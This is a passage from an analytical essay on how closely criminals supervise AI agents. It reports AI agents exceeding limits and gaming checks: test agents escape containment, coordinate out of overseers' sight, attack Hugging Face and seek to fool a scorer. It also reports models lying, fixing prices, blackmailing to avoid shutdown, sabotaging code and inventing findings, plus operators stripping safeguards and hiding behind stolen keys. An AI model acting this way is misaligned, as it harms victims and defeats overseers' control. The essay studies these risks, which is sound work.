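Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found another candidate after an unidentified attacker's agent started a file server in its own working directory, exposing the attacker's tools. The session logs showed that the agent had searched for flaws by itself, downloaded published attack code and tried it on targets.

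An operator checking each step would probably have stopped the agent from publishing his files, so the mistake suggests that the agent was running unattended. But Unit 42 also says the attackers coordinated several AI platforms, which is a form of direction. It describes the attacks as attempted, so they may not have succeeded.

### Who made which decisions?

The division of labour between people and AI is clearer in other cases. In Aur0ra, described by Sophos, and 3AM, described by Bitdefender, people set the objectives and took the decisive steps themselves. Sophos and Bitdefender both sell security products.

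GTG-2002, the 2025 extortion campaign, was partly directed by a person. Its operator set rules and made requests, while the agent drafted the demands. JADEPUFFER's agent also wrote a ransom note, but there is no sign that anyone read it before the victim could read it.

The table separates four decisions that are often grouped under the word "autonomous". GTG-1002 was an espionage operation, but the table includes it because its approvals are the best documented.

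| Case and operator | The target | The methods | The moment of harm | The payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JADEPUFFER, first attack (apparently criminal) | A person, according to Clark's later statements | Mostly the agent; the source of one crucial password is disputed | The agent encrypted and deleted the data; nobody outside the operation knows whether a person ordered or approved it | The agent produced the note, with an address that may not have been the operator's |
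| JADEPUFFER, second attack (apparently criminal) | Probably the operator, who returned to the same server | The operator supplied ENCFORGE; the agent worked out how to run it | The agent tried to start the encryption; its success is unconfirmed | The note told victims to email for instructions |
| exploit_agent (unknown) | Unclear, though the focus on France suggests a person's preference | The system found the flaws and wrote the attacks | The system launched attacks without approval; who ran the later stages is unclear | No known demand |
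| GTG-2002 (criminal) | The operator set the ranking rules and the agent helped to apply them | Mostly the agent, guided by the operator's preferences | The agent took the data, with some specific requests from the operator | The agent proposed sums and drafted notes; the final decision is unclear |
| GTG-1002 (suspected state-backed) | People | Mostly agents, after a person approved the active attack | People approved what to take | None, because the aim was espionage |

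## Why would criminals supervise their agents less than other users do?

JADEPUFFER's operator seems to have left an agent alone with a victim's databases, and the agent destroyed data that the victim might have paid to recover. Premise 3, that an agent under loose supervision may act beyond its instructions, matters much more if criminals routinely supervise their agents this loosely. We have reason to expect that they would, because a criminal loses less than a lawful user when an agent harms someone, and he also wants to keep anyone else from stopping it. We call this the permissive-overseer argument, and it rests on four differences between criminals and lawful users.

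A model's refusal may save a lawful company from a scandal, but it only gets in a criminal's way. Criminals therefore have a reason to weaken a model's safeguards, or to rent a model that someone else has already weakened.

Criminals also don't have to answer to bystanders their agents harm. Suppose an agent crashes a hospital's appointment system while looking for files. A security firm testing the network with permission would have to answer to the hospital and perhaps compensate it, while a thief who already has the files loses nothing from the crash.

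The company that provides a model can look for abuse and close accounts, which makes it a second overseer. Lawful customers mostly accept this oversight, but criminals try to hide from it.

Finally, criminals gain from running many attacks at once. One person can't read all the work of agents attacking 300 organisations, so an operator who profits from volume has to leave most of it unread.

Criminals check their agents less because they are indifferent to bystanders and gain from operating at high volume. Removing the agent's refusals and hiding from the provider don't necessarily reduce this checking, since a gang could do both and still read every step. But they leave little else to stop the agent if the operator isn't looking.

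### The agent in Symantec's decoy

The most explicit evidence of what one operator wanted comes from a fake unprotected AI service that the security vendor Symantec ran as a decoy in the summer of 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), unidentified operators mistook it for a working model and sent it their agent's complete instructions. The agent was to find new targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency, so the operators were probably criminals after money. In what they called "Skynet" mode, the agent could take up to 100,000 steps without asking a person for approval.

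The instructions gave the agent about 74 tools and included material meant to weaken a commercial model's safeguards. They closely fit the permissive-overseer argument because the operators tried to remove both refusals and human approval, on a computer they believed they were stealing from a stranger.

But 100,000 steps is a limit the operators set, and nobody saw an agent take that many. As Infosecurity Magazine points out, the decoy did not execute the attackers' tools. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* says the agent installed miners and stole credentials, but also notes that Symantec gave no number of attackers or successful compromises. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, but that total doesn't show either number, because most of the requests came from a general search for open models, working keys and exposed settings.

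An operator who tells an agent not to ask permission may still be watching it. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, caught another unidentified operator using a hijacked model to attack a French shopping site. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that the agent was told to run for more than 2,000 steps without requesting permission. But the logs contained repeated commands to retry, which Zenity takes as a sign that a live operator was steering the attack. The operator may have turned off the requests because they were a nuisance, and stepped in when something went wrong.

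The operators in the Symantec case could have meant to do the same, but very unlikely for the whole run, because 100,000 steps at ten seconds each would take more than 11 days.

### The market in stolen access

Symantec's researchers think the agent's tools for finding leaked keys and open models were meant to keep it running, with each break-in providing model access for the next. Using models through stolen access, known as LLMjacking, makes long runs cheap for the operator and helps hide them from the model's provider.

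Clark (2026), in *LLMjacking evolved*, writes that his company, the security vendor Sysdig, coined the term in May 2024. Sysdig estimated then that an attack could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day, which now looks low. In *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), Google, which also sells security products, describes cases its Mandiant division handled. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that in some of these cases the victim's bill rose by more than $100,000 in a day, and that the largest bill reached $1 million before the attackers lost access.

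Criminals have begun to specialise in the trade in stolen access to AI models. Some break into companies and steal the access, while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool and resell it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* reports prices from $0.10 to $25 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). Google found these prices on Russian- and Chinese-language marketplaces, and some of the models on sale have weakened safeguards, according to IT-Administrator's *Google warnt*.

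One of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, so Google thinks the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. A criminal who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, or about 17 a second, which cost the company that owned the keys nearly $1 million. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that the security firm Pillar Security found another reseller offering stolen access to more than 30 providers at well below cost.

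An operator who buys model access from criminals may not know which model is running his agent, or when it will stop. Jet Night has had several outages, probably because victims found that their keys had been stolen and cancelled them. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking criminal group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details.

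Some operators don't have to buy anything, because they can use other people's servers. Clark cites researchers who found about 175,000 servers running one popular program for hosting models, all reachable from the internet. The program requires no password by default. Clark calls this capacity "unmetered and unattributed", because no provider counts the requests or connects them with a customer. A server's owner might notice that the machine is busy, but is unlikely to see that it is being used to plan a crime.

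GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal whose agents attacked web applications unsupervised, targeted AI companies to get their keys. He had earlier stolen about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and wanted $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it. He then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up the vendor's keys to several providers' models. His operation automatically switched from his own keys to the stolen ones and used them to keep attacking the vendor and unrelated targets. In a later campaign, he attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, repeating a method that had worked once, with small changes for each target. He said he wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but he never got it.

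Anthropic says stolen keys give operators something to sell, free computing, and cover, because the activity appears to belong to the key's owner. This cover can last for weeks. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and the French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign on stolen keys for a month, mixing his requests with those of the legitimate owners. Anthropic eventually found these operators, so a stolen key delays detection by the provider more than it prevents it.

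### When is it worth reviewing an agent's work?

An operator has to decide whether reading the agent's work is worth his time, so cheap computing alone doesn't make him careless. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what his decision depends on.

Suppose 2% of an agent's attacks succeed when nobody reviews them. Review raises this to 5%, because the operator catches mistakes, but costs $200 of his time for each target. Leaving out computing costs, his expected gain from one target is:

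- unattended: 0.02 × payoff
- reviewed: (0.05 × payoff) − $200

| Payoff if the attack succeeds (invented) | Expected gain, unattended | Expected gain, reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $100 | $50 |
| $500,000 | $10,000 | $24,800 |

Review adds three percentage points to the chance of success, so at $200 per target it is worthwhile only when the payoff exceeds about $6,700. By this calculation, criminals would review runs against large targets and leave runs against small ones unattended. The effect is stronger when there are many targets. In the ARTEX campaign where agents worked through 292 targets with no further instructions, reviewing every target at this invented price would have cost $58,400.

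Computing costs also affect whether review is worthwhile. Suppose each attack uses $150 of computing, with or without review. Attacking a $5,000 target then loses money either way. Reviewed attacks break even at a payoff of $7,000 and unattended ones at $7,500, so an operator who pays full price for computing should review every attack worth making. If he steals the computing, targets worth less than $6,700 become profitable, and he earns the most by attacking all of them unattended.

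With these numbers, unattended attacks make sense only if computing costs less than about $133 a target. Stolen access could therefore reduce supervision even if criminals' attitudes to risk stay the same, because it makes it worthwhile to attack victims who don't justify a person's time. Cheap legitimate models, such as the DeepSeek ones that attackers favoured for ARTEX, could have the same effect, so cracking down on LLMjacking might not make much difference if legitimate access is already cheap enough.

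Software can also do some of the reviewing. Clark describes an attack tool that an unidentified developer was testing on a stolen model server in June 2026. The tool used a separate conventional program to check whether each attack had worked, rather than relying on the language model's answer. The developer used only practice targets, and Clark accepts that the tool's purpose might be legitimate. One of GTG-50020's processes also put the agents' findings through a second test for working access before they reached a report. If automatic checks raised unattended success from 2% to 4% in the invented example, a person's review would add only one percentage point and would be worthwhile only for payoffs above $20,000.

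Anthropic, too, thinks that cheaper attacks encourage "higher-volume, lower-touch operations", though this is economic reasoning, not a measurement of how much operators supervise.

An operator often learns what a target is worth from the agent, so the weakest assumption is that he knows this before he decides whether to review the target. He could then sensibly let agents search unattended and step in when they find something valuable. The Chinese-speaking espionage group, whose state backing is uncertain, worked somewhat like this. Its members mostly developed the system and read its output, and took part in intrusions once the automated work had produced a way in. This saves a lot of effort, but it leaves the agent unsupervised while it decides which systems to test and how aggressively to test them.

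### What a wayward agent costs a criminal

Criminals do care about some of the mistakes an agent can make. Extortion works only if the victim believes that paying will help, so an agent that destroys the victim's data also damages the operator's business. This matters most to a gang that works under a known name, because future victims may hear whether earlier ones got their files back, while an operator with no reputation to protect can be more careless.

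An agent that sets off alarms may also ruin its operator's whole intrusion. In the Aur0ra ransomware attacks, one criminal told his agent to stop guessing administrators' passwords and try "less noisy" methods, according to findings by the security vendor Sophos reported in Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026). He presumably gave that order because he had seen what the agent was doing. He may also have been reading its work because it failed so often. The security firm Gambit Security found that most of the agent's commands in these attacks missed their objective on the first attempt, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports.

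Another ransomware case provides more detail about supervision. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu, who works for the security vendor Bitdefender, analyses an attack on a group of UK schools by a criminal affiliate of the 3AM gang. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, whether one detail had changed or the whole command had been rewritten. A person would normally need longer for a rewrite. But moving on to a new task took minutes, as one would expect if a person was reading the results and choosing the next step while a model handled the retries.

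Baciu couldn't examine the attacker's machine, so he can't rule out that a person was copying text to and from a chatbot. If his reading is right, the operator reviewed the agent's work between tasks and left it alone during them, so each unattended run was very short, with far fewer than 100,000 steps.

Google found that current attack frameworks give up stealth for speed. This could lead criminals to supervise their agents more or less closely, depending on how much they need to stay hidden. A gang that needs to remain undetected in one company's network for days has a good reason to restrain its agent. An operator attacking hundreds of neglected websites may accept being noticed by half of them. Google also expects these systems to become stealthier as the models improve, and human involvement to fall. If Google is right, criminals will have less need to supervise their agents to avoid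 detection.

In the invented calculation, suppose an unattended attack carries an extra 1% risk of exposing a server that is worth $20,000 to the operator's other campaigns, and review removes that risk. The expected loss is $200, which equals the cost of the review, so review becomes worthwhile for any target, however small. An operator with valuable infrastructure would then have more reason to watch closely than one who works through other people's servers and has less to lose.

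The known cases fit the prediction about payoffs fairly well. Aur0ra and 3AM are ransomware operations, where one success can bring in a lot of money, and people stayed closely involved. The agent Symantec described was meant to mine cryptocurrency, which usually earns little from each machine, and its operators planned for very long runs. JADEPUFFER is an exception, because its operator apparently wanted a ransom but left the agent to work alone. These are only a few cases that security vendors found interesting enough to publish, so they make the prediction plausible but don't confirm it.

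Even an attentive criminal supervises his agent selectively. He will stop it from drawing attention or ruining a ransom, because those cost him money. He has no such reason to stop many acts that hurt only other people, such as crashing the hospital's appointment system. So the opposing case is a good reply to the claim that criminals don't watch their agents, but a much weaker reply to the worry about harm to bystanders.

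### Are lawful users any different?

Many lawful users also supervise their agents loosely. Cunningham (2026), who works for the security vendor Darktrace, discusses interim guidance on AI agents from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. She observes that organisations are already using agents while the standards and controls for them remain unsettled. This is evidence that adoption has outpaced oversight, though it doesn't measure how often people approve an agent's actions without reading them.

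Commercial products also make loose supervision easy. Zenity caught another unidentified attacker by accident when he routed a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through one of Zenity's decoys. He had set Codex to its most permissive configuration, which a programmer tired of approving routine commands can also choose. The owners of the 175,000 exposed model servers supervise their systems so little that strangers can use them.

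The calculation about payoffs applies to a programmer as much as to the thief. A programmer often has good reason to approve every request unread. If the agent is editing a copy of his code and he can undo its changes, he gains very little by reading each step.

Criminals will probably supervise their agents less than companies do when the agents' mistakes harm other people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an unattended agent has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs a customer $50,000. A company that has to pay for the damage expects to lose $500, so a $200 review that prevents the outage is worthwhile even if it has no other benefit. A criminal expects to pay nothing for the same outage unless the police catch him, so he skips the review. In practice the difference is smaller than in this example, because the employee who approves the agent's actions rarely pays for an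 outage himself. If his manager judges him on speed, he also has an incentive to skip the review.

Criminals probably differ from lawful users only by degree in how closely they watch their agents, and the most careful gangs may well watch more closely than the most casual companies. The larger difference is who else can intervene. A company that never reads its agent's logs still normally uses a model with its safeguards in place, under an account in its own name. If the agent starts attacking strangers, the provider can warn the company, and the people it harms can find out whom to call. When a criminal runs the same agent on a stolen key, the warning goes to the key's owner, who didn't know the agent existed.

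## Do agents with criminal goals use means their operators never asked for?

Loose supervision gives an agent the opportunity to act beyond its instructions, but premise 3 also requires a reason why it would. The simplest reason is that instructions leave most things out. Suppose a thief has the logins to 500 customer accounts at an online shop and tells an agent to make money from them. He doesn't say whether to spend the customers' credit, sell the logins or threaten the customers. He doesn't mention his own savings either, because it never occurs to him that they might be at risk. The agent has to choose a means that he didn't specifically ask for.

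A human accomplice would fill gaps in the thief's instructions with what he knows about the thief, such as how much risk he takes and whom he would never rob. An agent has only its instructions, what it finds along the way and what it learned in training. It also needs a way to measure its progress, and it may settle on a proxy, most obviously the balance of the wallet that receives the proceeds. That balance normally rises as the thief gets richer, but it also rises if the agent moves money into it from his other wallet, or sells a login for $20 when he could have used it for months. The more ways an agent can find to raise the balance, the more likely it is that one of them doesn't benefit the thief.

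### Three explanations for a surprising act

When an agent does something its operator didn't ask for, it may have made an error. For example, the thief's agent might misread the shop's replies and sell 50 logins that no longer work. The agent might also have found a way to serve the operator that he didn't request, such as threatening customers who then pay. Or it might defeat the operator's purpose without making a mistake, as when it moves the thief's savings to raise the balance even though it has a record showing that the money is his.

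To tell these explanations apart, investigators need to know what the operator asked for and what information the agent had when it acted. The size of the loss doesn't help, because an error can hurt the thief as much as a badly chosen proxy. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, also considers what information an agent had when separating lies from mistakes. In its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a false statement counts as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

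The agent's next actions can also help show whether an act was a mistake. An agent will often correct a mistake once it sees the result, so if it can see that an act hurt its operator and then repeats it, the act was probably not a mistake. Investigators who have the model and its instructions can also rerun the job with an added instruction, such as an order to leave the thief's other wallet alone. If the conduct stops, a gap in the original instructions probably caused it. The problem is more serious if the agent looks for a way around the new instruction.

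### JADEPUFFER's lost key

In the first JADEPUFFER attack, the agent encrypted a company's records with a key that it never stored, so the company probably couldn't have recovered them by paying the ransom. This seems to defeat the purpose of extortion, but it was more likely an error than a deliberate choice by the agent.

Two minutes after leaving the ransom note, the agent replaced it with a version that gave the exact number of encrypted records, according to Clark. Since it was still improving the demand, the loss of the decryption key looks more like an oversight than a lack of interest in payment. ENCFORGE, the operator's next tool, preserved the keys, and Clark found that it could also resume after an interruption without corrupting files by encrypting them twice. Its note gave victims seven days to make contact before the key was destroyed. Whoever designed it wanted the files to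 be recoverable, so the lost key in the first attack was probably not part of the plan, though Clark doesn't draw this conclusion himself.

ZeroFox, a security vendor, similarly thinks the code that autonomous agents currently produce is unreliable and likely to result in extortion demands that don't work.

The deletion of whole databases is harder to classify. In the comment where it claimed there was a backup, the agent also called them "High-ROI databases to drop" (ROI is return on investment). If there had been a backup, deleting the originals would have put more pressure on the victim. The agent might therefore have deleted them unasked to serve the operator, a plan undermined by its false belief that a backup existed. But the operator may have ordered the deletions.

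Another possible explanation is that the agent was pursuing damage as a proxy for payment. It did choose one database for deletion because it was the largest, but a human extortionist who believed the backup existed would also have started with the most valuable data. To establish that the agent was pursuing damage, investigators would need its instructions and evidence that it knew the backup didn't exist. Sysdig never saw the instructions and has published no such evidence.

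### What other criminal cases contain

Other cases are similarly ambiguous. The agent that exposed its operator's files to Unit 42 almost certainly did so by mistake, since only the researchers gained from it. In the Aur0ra attacks, the operator had to tell his agent to stop guessing passwords so noisily. The agent had apparently picked a method that served the goal he had given it but conflicted with his wish to stay hidden, and he may not have told it about that wish.

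Claude invented findings during the state-backed GTG-1002 campaign. These could be plain errors, or Claude could have been pursuing reports of success as a proxy for success itself. To tell which, someone would have to check whether the failed result was in the model's context when it wrote the report. Anthropic could check this in its logs but hasn't published the answer.

No documented criminal agent has been shown to pursue an aim of its own. This is limited reassurance, because investigators rarely have the agent's instructions, which they would need to recognise such an aim. But errors and gaps in the instructions adequately explain the known cases.

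Writers on this subject sometimes cite ChaosGPT, an agent that an anonymous person set up in 2023 with goals that included destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and achieved nothing. Its operator had given it those goals, so it is not an example of an agent departing from its orders.

Laboratory studies have found clearer departures from what operators asked for. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe frontier models that sabotaged code while working as autonomous agents in simulations. In their experiments the year before, some models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. These case studies used scenarios built by researchers, so they show that agents can act against the people they work for, but not how often agents used by criminals would do so.

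### What agents do when the only goal is profit

Andon Labs' simulated businesses give models a goal closer to the thief's instruction to make money. *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500, a vending machine and one simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refund requests, which takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat it. The model is told it will be "judged solely" on its bank balance at the end of the year. In a competitive version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other, but each is scored on its own balance.

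These are the September 2026 results for five models. The balances come from the solo version and the price-fixing from the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance | Deception | Price-fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for | None |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented rival bids from suppliers | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
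| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate shipments | None |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers | None; considered it about thirty times and rejected it |

The lies were often calculated. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had requested but failed to get. The competitor matched the false price.

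Judged by its instructions, the agent served its operator's goal through means the operator hadn't asked for. Agents in the same simulations also made many plain mistakes. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as its predecessor did, and in one run it paid over $9,000 for a worthless "membership". It would be hard to tell from the final balance alone whether an agent had tried to cheat others and failed or had been defrauded itself.

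Collusion varied a lot between models. Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and it steered competitors towards expensive suppliers, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Opus 4.8 colluded less often, but in one run it agreed to fix prices after reasoning that the rules didn't appear to forbid it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. When it declined to act unethically, it usually cited the risk of punishment, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had cited ethics. If the stated reason is the real one, Opus 4.8's restraint might not carry over to settings where nobody punishes the agent, and criminals have little reason to punish it when only their victims suffer.

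Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally likely to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that coordinated prices was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

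In one run, Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing it as "market stabilization". A lack of information about the rules therefore doesn't explain why it considered price-fixing.

The simulations have two weaknesses as evidence about crime. First, the models often knew they were in a simulation, and Fable 5 gave this as a reason for not paying a customer. We can't tell from the experiments whether they would behave better with real victims. Second, the instructions made the bank balance the only measure of success, which pushed the models towards whatever raised it. But a thief also gives his agent a financial goal and says little about methods, so these instructions bring the simulations closer to his case.

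The results also don't show that cheating earns an agent more money, since the best performer never lied. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* mentions Opus 5's record balance together with its broken agreements with rivals, but the balance comes from solo runs, in which it had no rivals. An agent may therefore use means its operator never asked for even when it could do better without them.

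A simpler experiment tested what happens when the operator does mention the means. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), language models set prices for two competing firms. When told to maximise profit, they charged $1.55 on average, and the average profit gain was 0.20, on a scale where 0 usually means ordinary competition and 1 means monopoly. When they were also told to avoid collusion, the average price fell to $1.47 and the gain to zero. The profit gain under the first instruction varied widely between runs (± 0.16), so the effect of the added instruction may be smaller or larger than the averages suggest. Still, it seems that an operator who anticipates unwanted means and cares about avoiding them can rule some out just by naming them.

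### Does training for harmful work change the rest of a model's conduct?

The models discussed so far have been ordinary commercial ones. Some criminals use modified models, and training a model to do one harmful thing can change how it behaves in other situations.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered this by accident and called it emergent misalignment. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. On eight questions they had selected about other subjects, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50%.

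Their control experiments matter more for criminal models. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code produced almost no misalignment. A model trained to accept harmful requests complied with far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but it rarely gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Training a model to deceive an innocent user seems to teach it something different from training it to comply with a harmful request.

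An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues found a related effect in November 2025. It examined reward hacking, which means getting credit from an automatic scorer without doing the task. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew it could cheat on. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways it had not been trained to. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversation, but much of the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

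The same study found a way to limit this spread, which is relevant to criminals. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model cheated just as much, but the spread to other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. This fits Betley's security-class result, where permission to do the bad thing also kept it from affecting much else.

Other researchers have reproduced emergent misalignment with different data and much smaller models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect in models that had never had safety training, but also that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. Most of these studies measure how models answer questions, which is only indirect evidence of what an agent would do during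 an intrusion.

### Would a model built for criminals be more obedient?

Criminals mostly haven't trained models in the ways these experiments did. Google found that most rely on established models. The operators in the Symantec case tried to weaken a model's safeguards through its instructions, which doesn't retrain the model. Where someone has retrained an open-weight model to stop refusing, the closest match is Betley's model that accepted harmful requests, which showed little wider misalignment.

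This supports an objection to premise 3. A model that refuses nothing does what its operator says, so it should be more predictable than one that weighs his orders against other considerations. The results on permission strengthen the objection. A criminal doesn't need to hide the purpose of the training from his own model, so he could end up with one that is harmful in exactly the ways he wanted.

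An agent's behavior would match its operator's wishes less closely if a criminal trained it by rewarding successful thefts. If the scoring were easy to fool, the training would resemble Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment, possibly without the instruction that limited the damage there. No published case describes a criminal doing this.

More obedience can also make an agent keep to its limits, at least when somebody sets them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The test is based on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a model that never exceeds its scope in one test may still do so elsewhere. But the result suggests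 that how often agents exceed a stated scope depends heavily on the model, and that a good enough developer can reduce it. An operator who buys stolen access without knowing which model he is getting can't count on that.

The objection is weaker when the operator hasn't stated any limits. An obedient agent told to make money still has to choose how, for example by robbing customers or blackmailing them. Removing an agent's refusals can also give it more options. Fable 5 lied and colluded but wouldn't commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. A version without refusals could presumably also have used fraud to raise the balance.

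The operator of a modified model can be more confident that it will commit a crime he asks for, but less sure which crimes it will commit if he gives it only a goal.

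## What have agents done when no criminal was behind them?

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack would have been a crime if a person had ordered it, but nobody had. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had authorised them to attack only practice targets. Investigators had both the agents' instructions and their written reasoning, unlike in most criminal cases. That makes this incident much better evidence than any criminal case for premise 3, that an agent under loose supervision may act beyond its instructions.

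### The exercise and the attack

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Each task specifies one flaw in one program. The instructions required the agent to use only that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, though their designers hadn't intended this. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report on the incident that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

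OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that those products use, and let some agents reason for far longer than customers' agents could. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

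OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but its containment failed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

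Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

### What were the agents after?

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. They could have submitted it and received full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had no such check, but because the agents expected one, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool it.

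Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search, because the agents hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR's investigators classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. About 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by learning about the scorer, and about 30 by finding solutions or records.

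These figures are rough. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They didn't have time to check this classification in detail. But the two explanations have similar implications, because in both the agents were pursuing a passing score instead of the skill it was a proxy for, which was what OpenAI wanted to measure.

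METR's investigators found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of scope. After noting this, one agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The transcripts contradict a July report in Fortune (2026) that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

A few agents held back. One refused to join because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people into giving access). But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

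The agents also influenced each other. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, because the results would help the rest. Trying to get a passing score doesn't fully explain that behavior. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks they extended the habit to channels it hadn't approved.

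OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation and could redact non-public information. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and its investigators say they noted every redaction that removed something important to their conclusions. They didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI did and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles by unintended means. In one of the training runs for the research model, such behaviour became more common as training went on.

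### Who could have stopped it?

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test but decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They took the system offline, made repairs and allowed testing to resume on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response didn't realise that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

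Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July, a day after another alert. It estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

An operator can supervise its agents too loosely even when it has a security team and a strong interest in preventing harm to others. The permissive-overseer argument predicts that criminals will supervise their agents less than lawful users do, and the OpenAI case is an exception. OpenAI had more reason to intervene than a criminal would, but it didn't understand what it was seeing.

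### Other tests that reached real people

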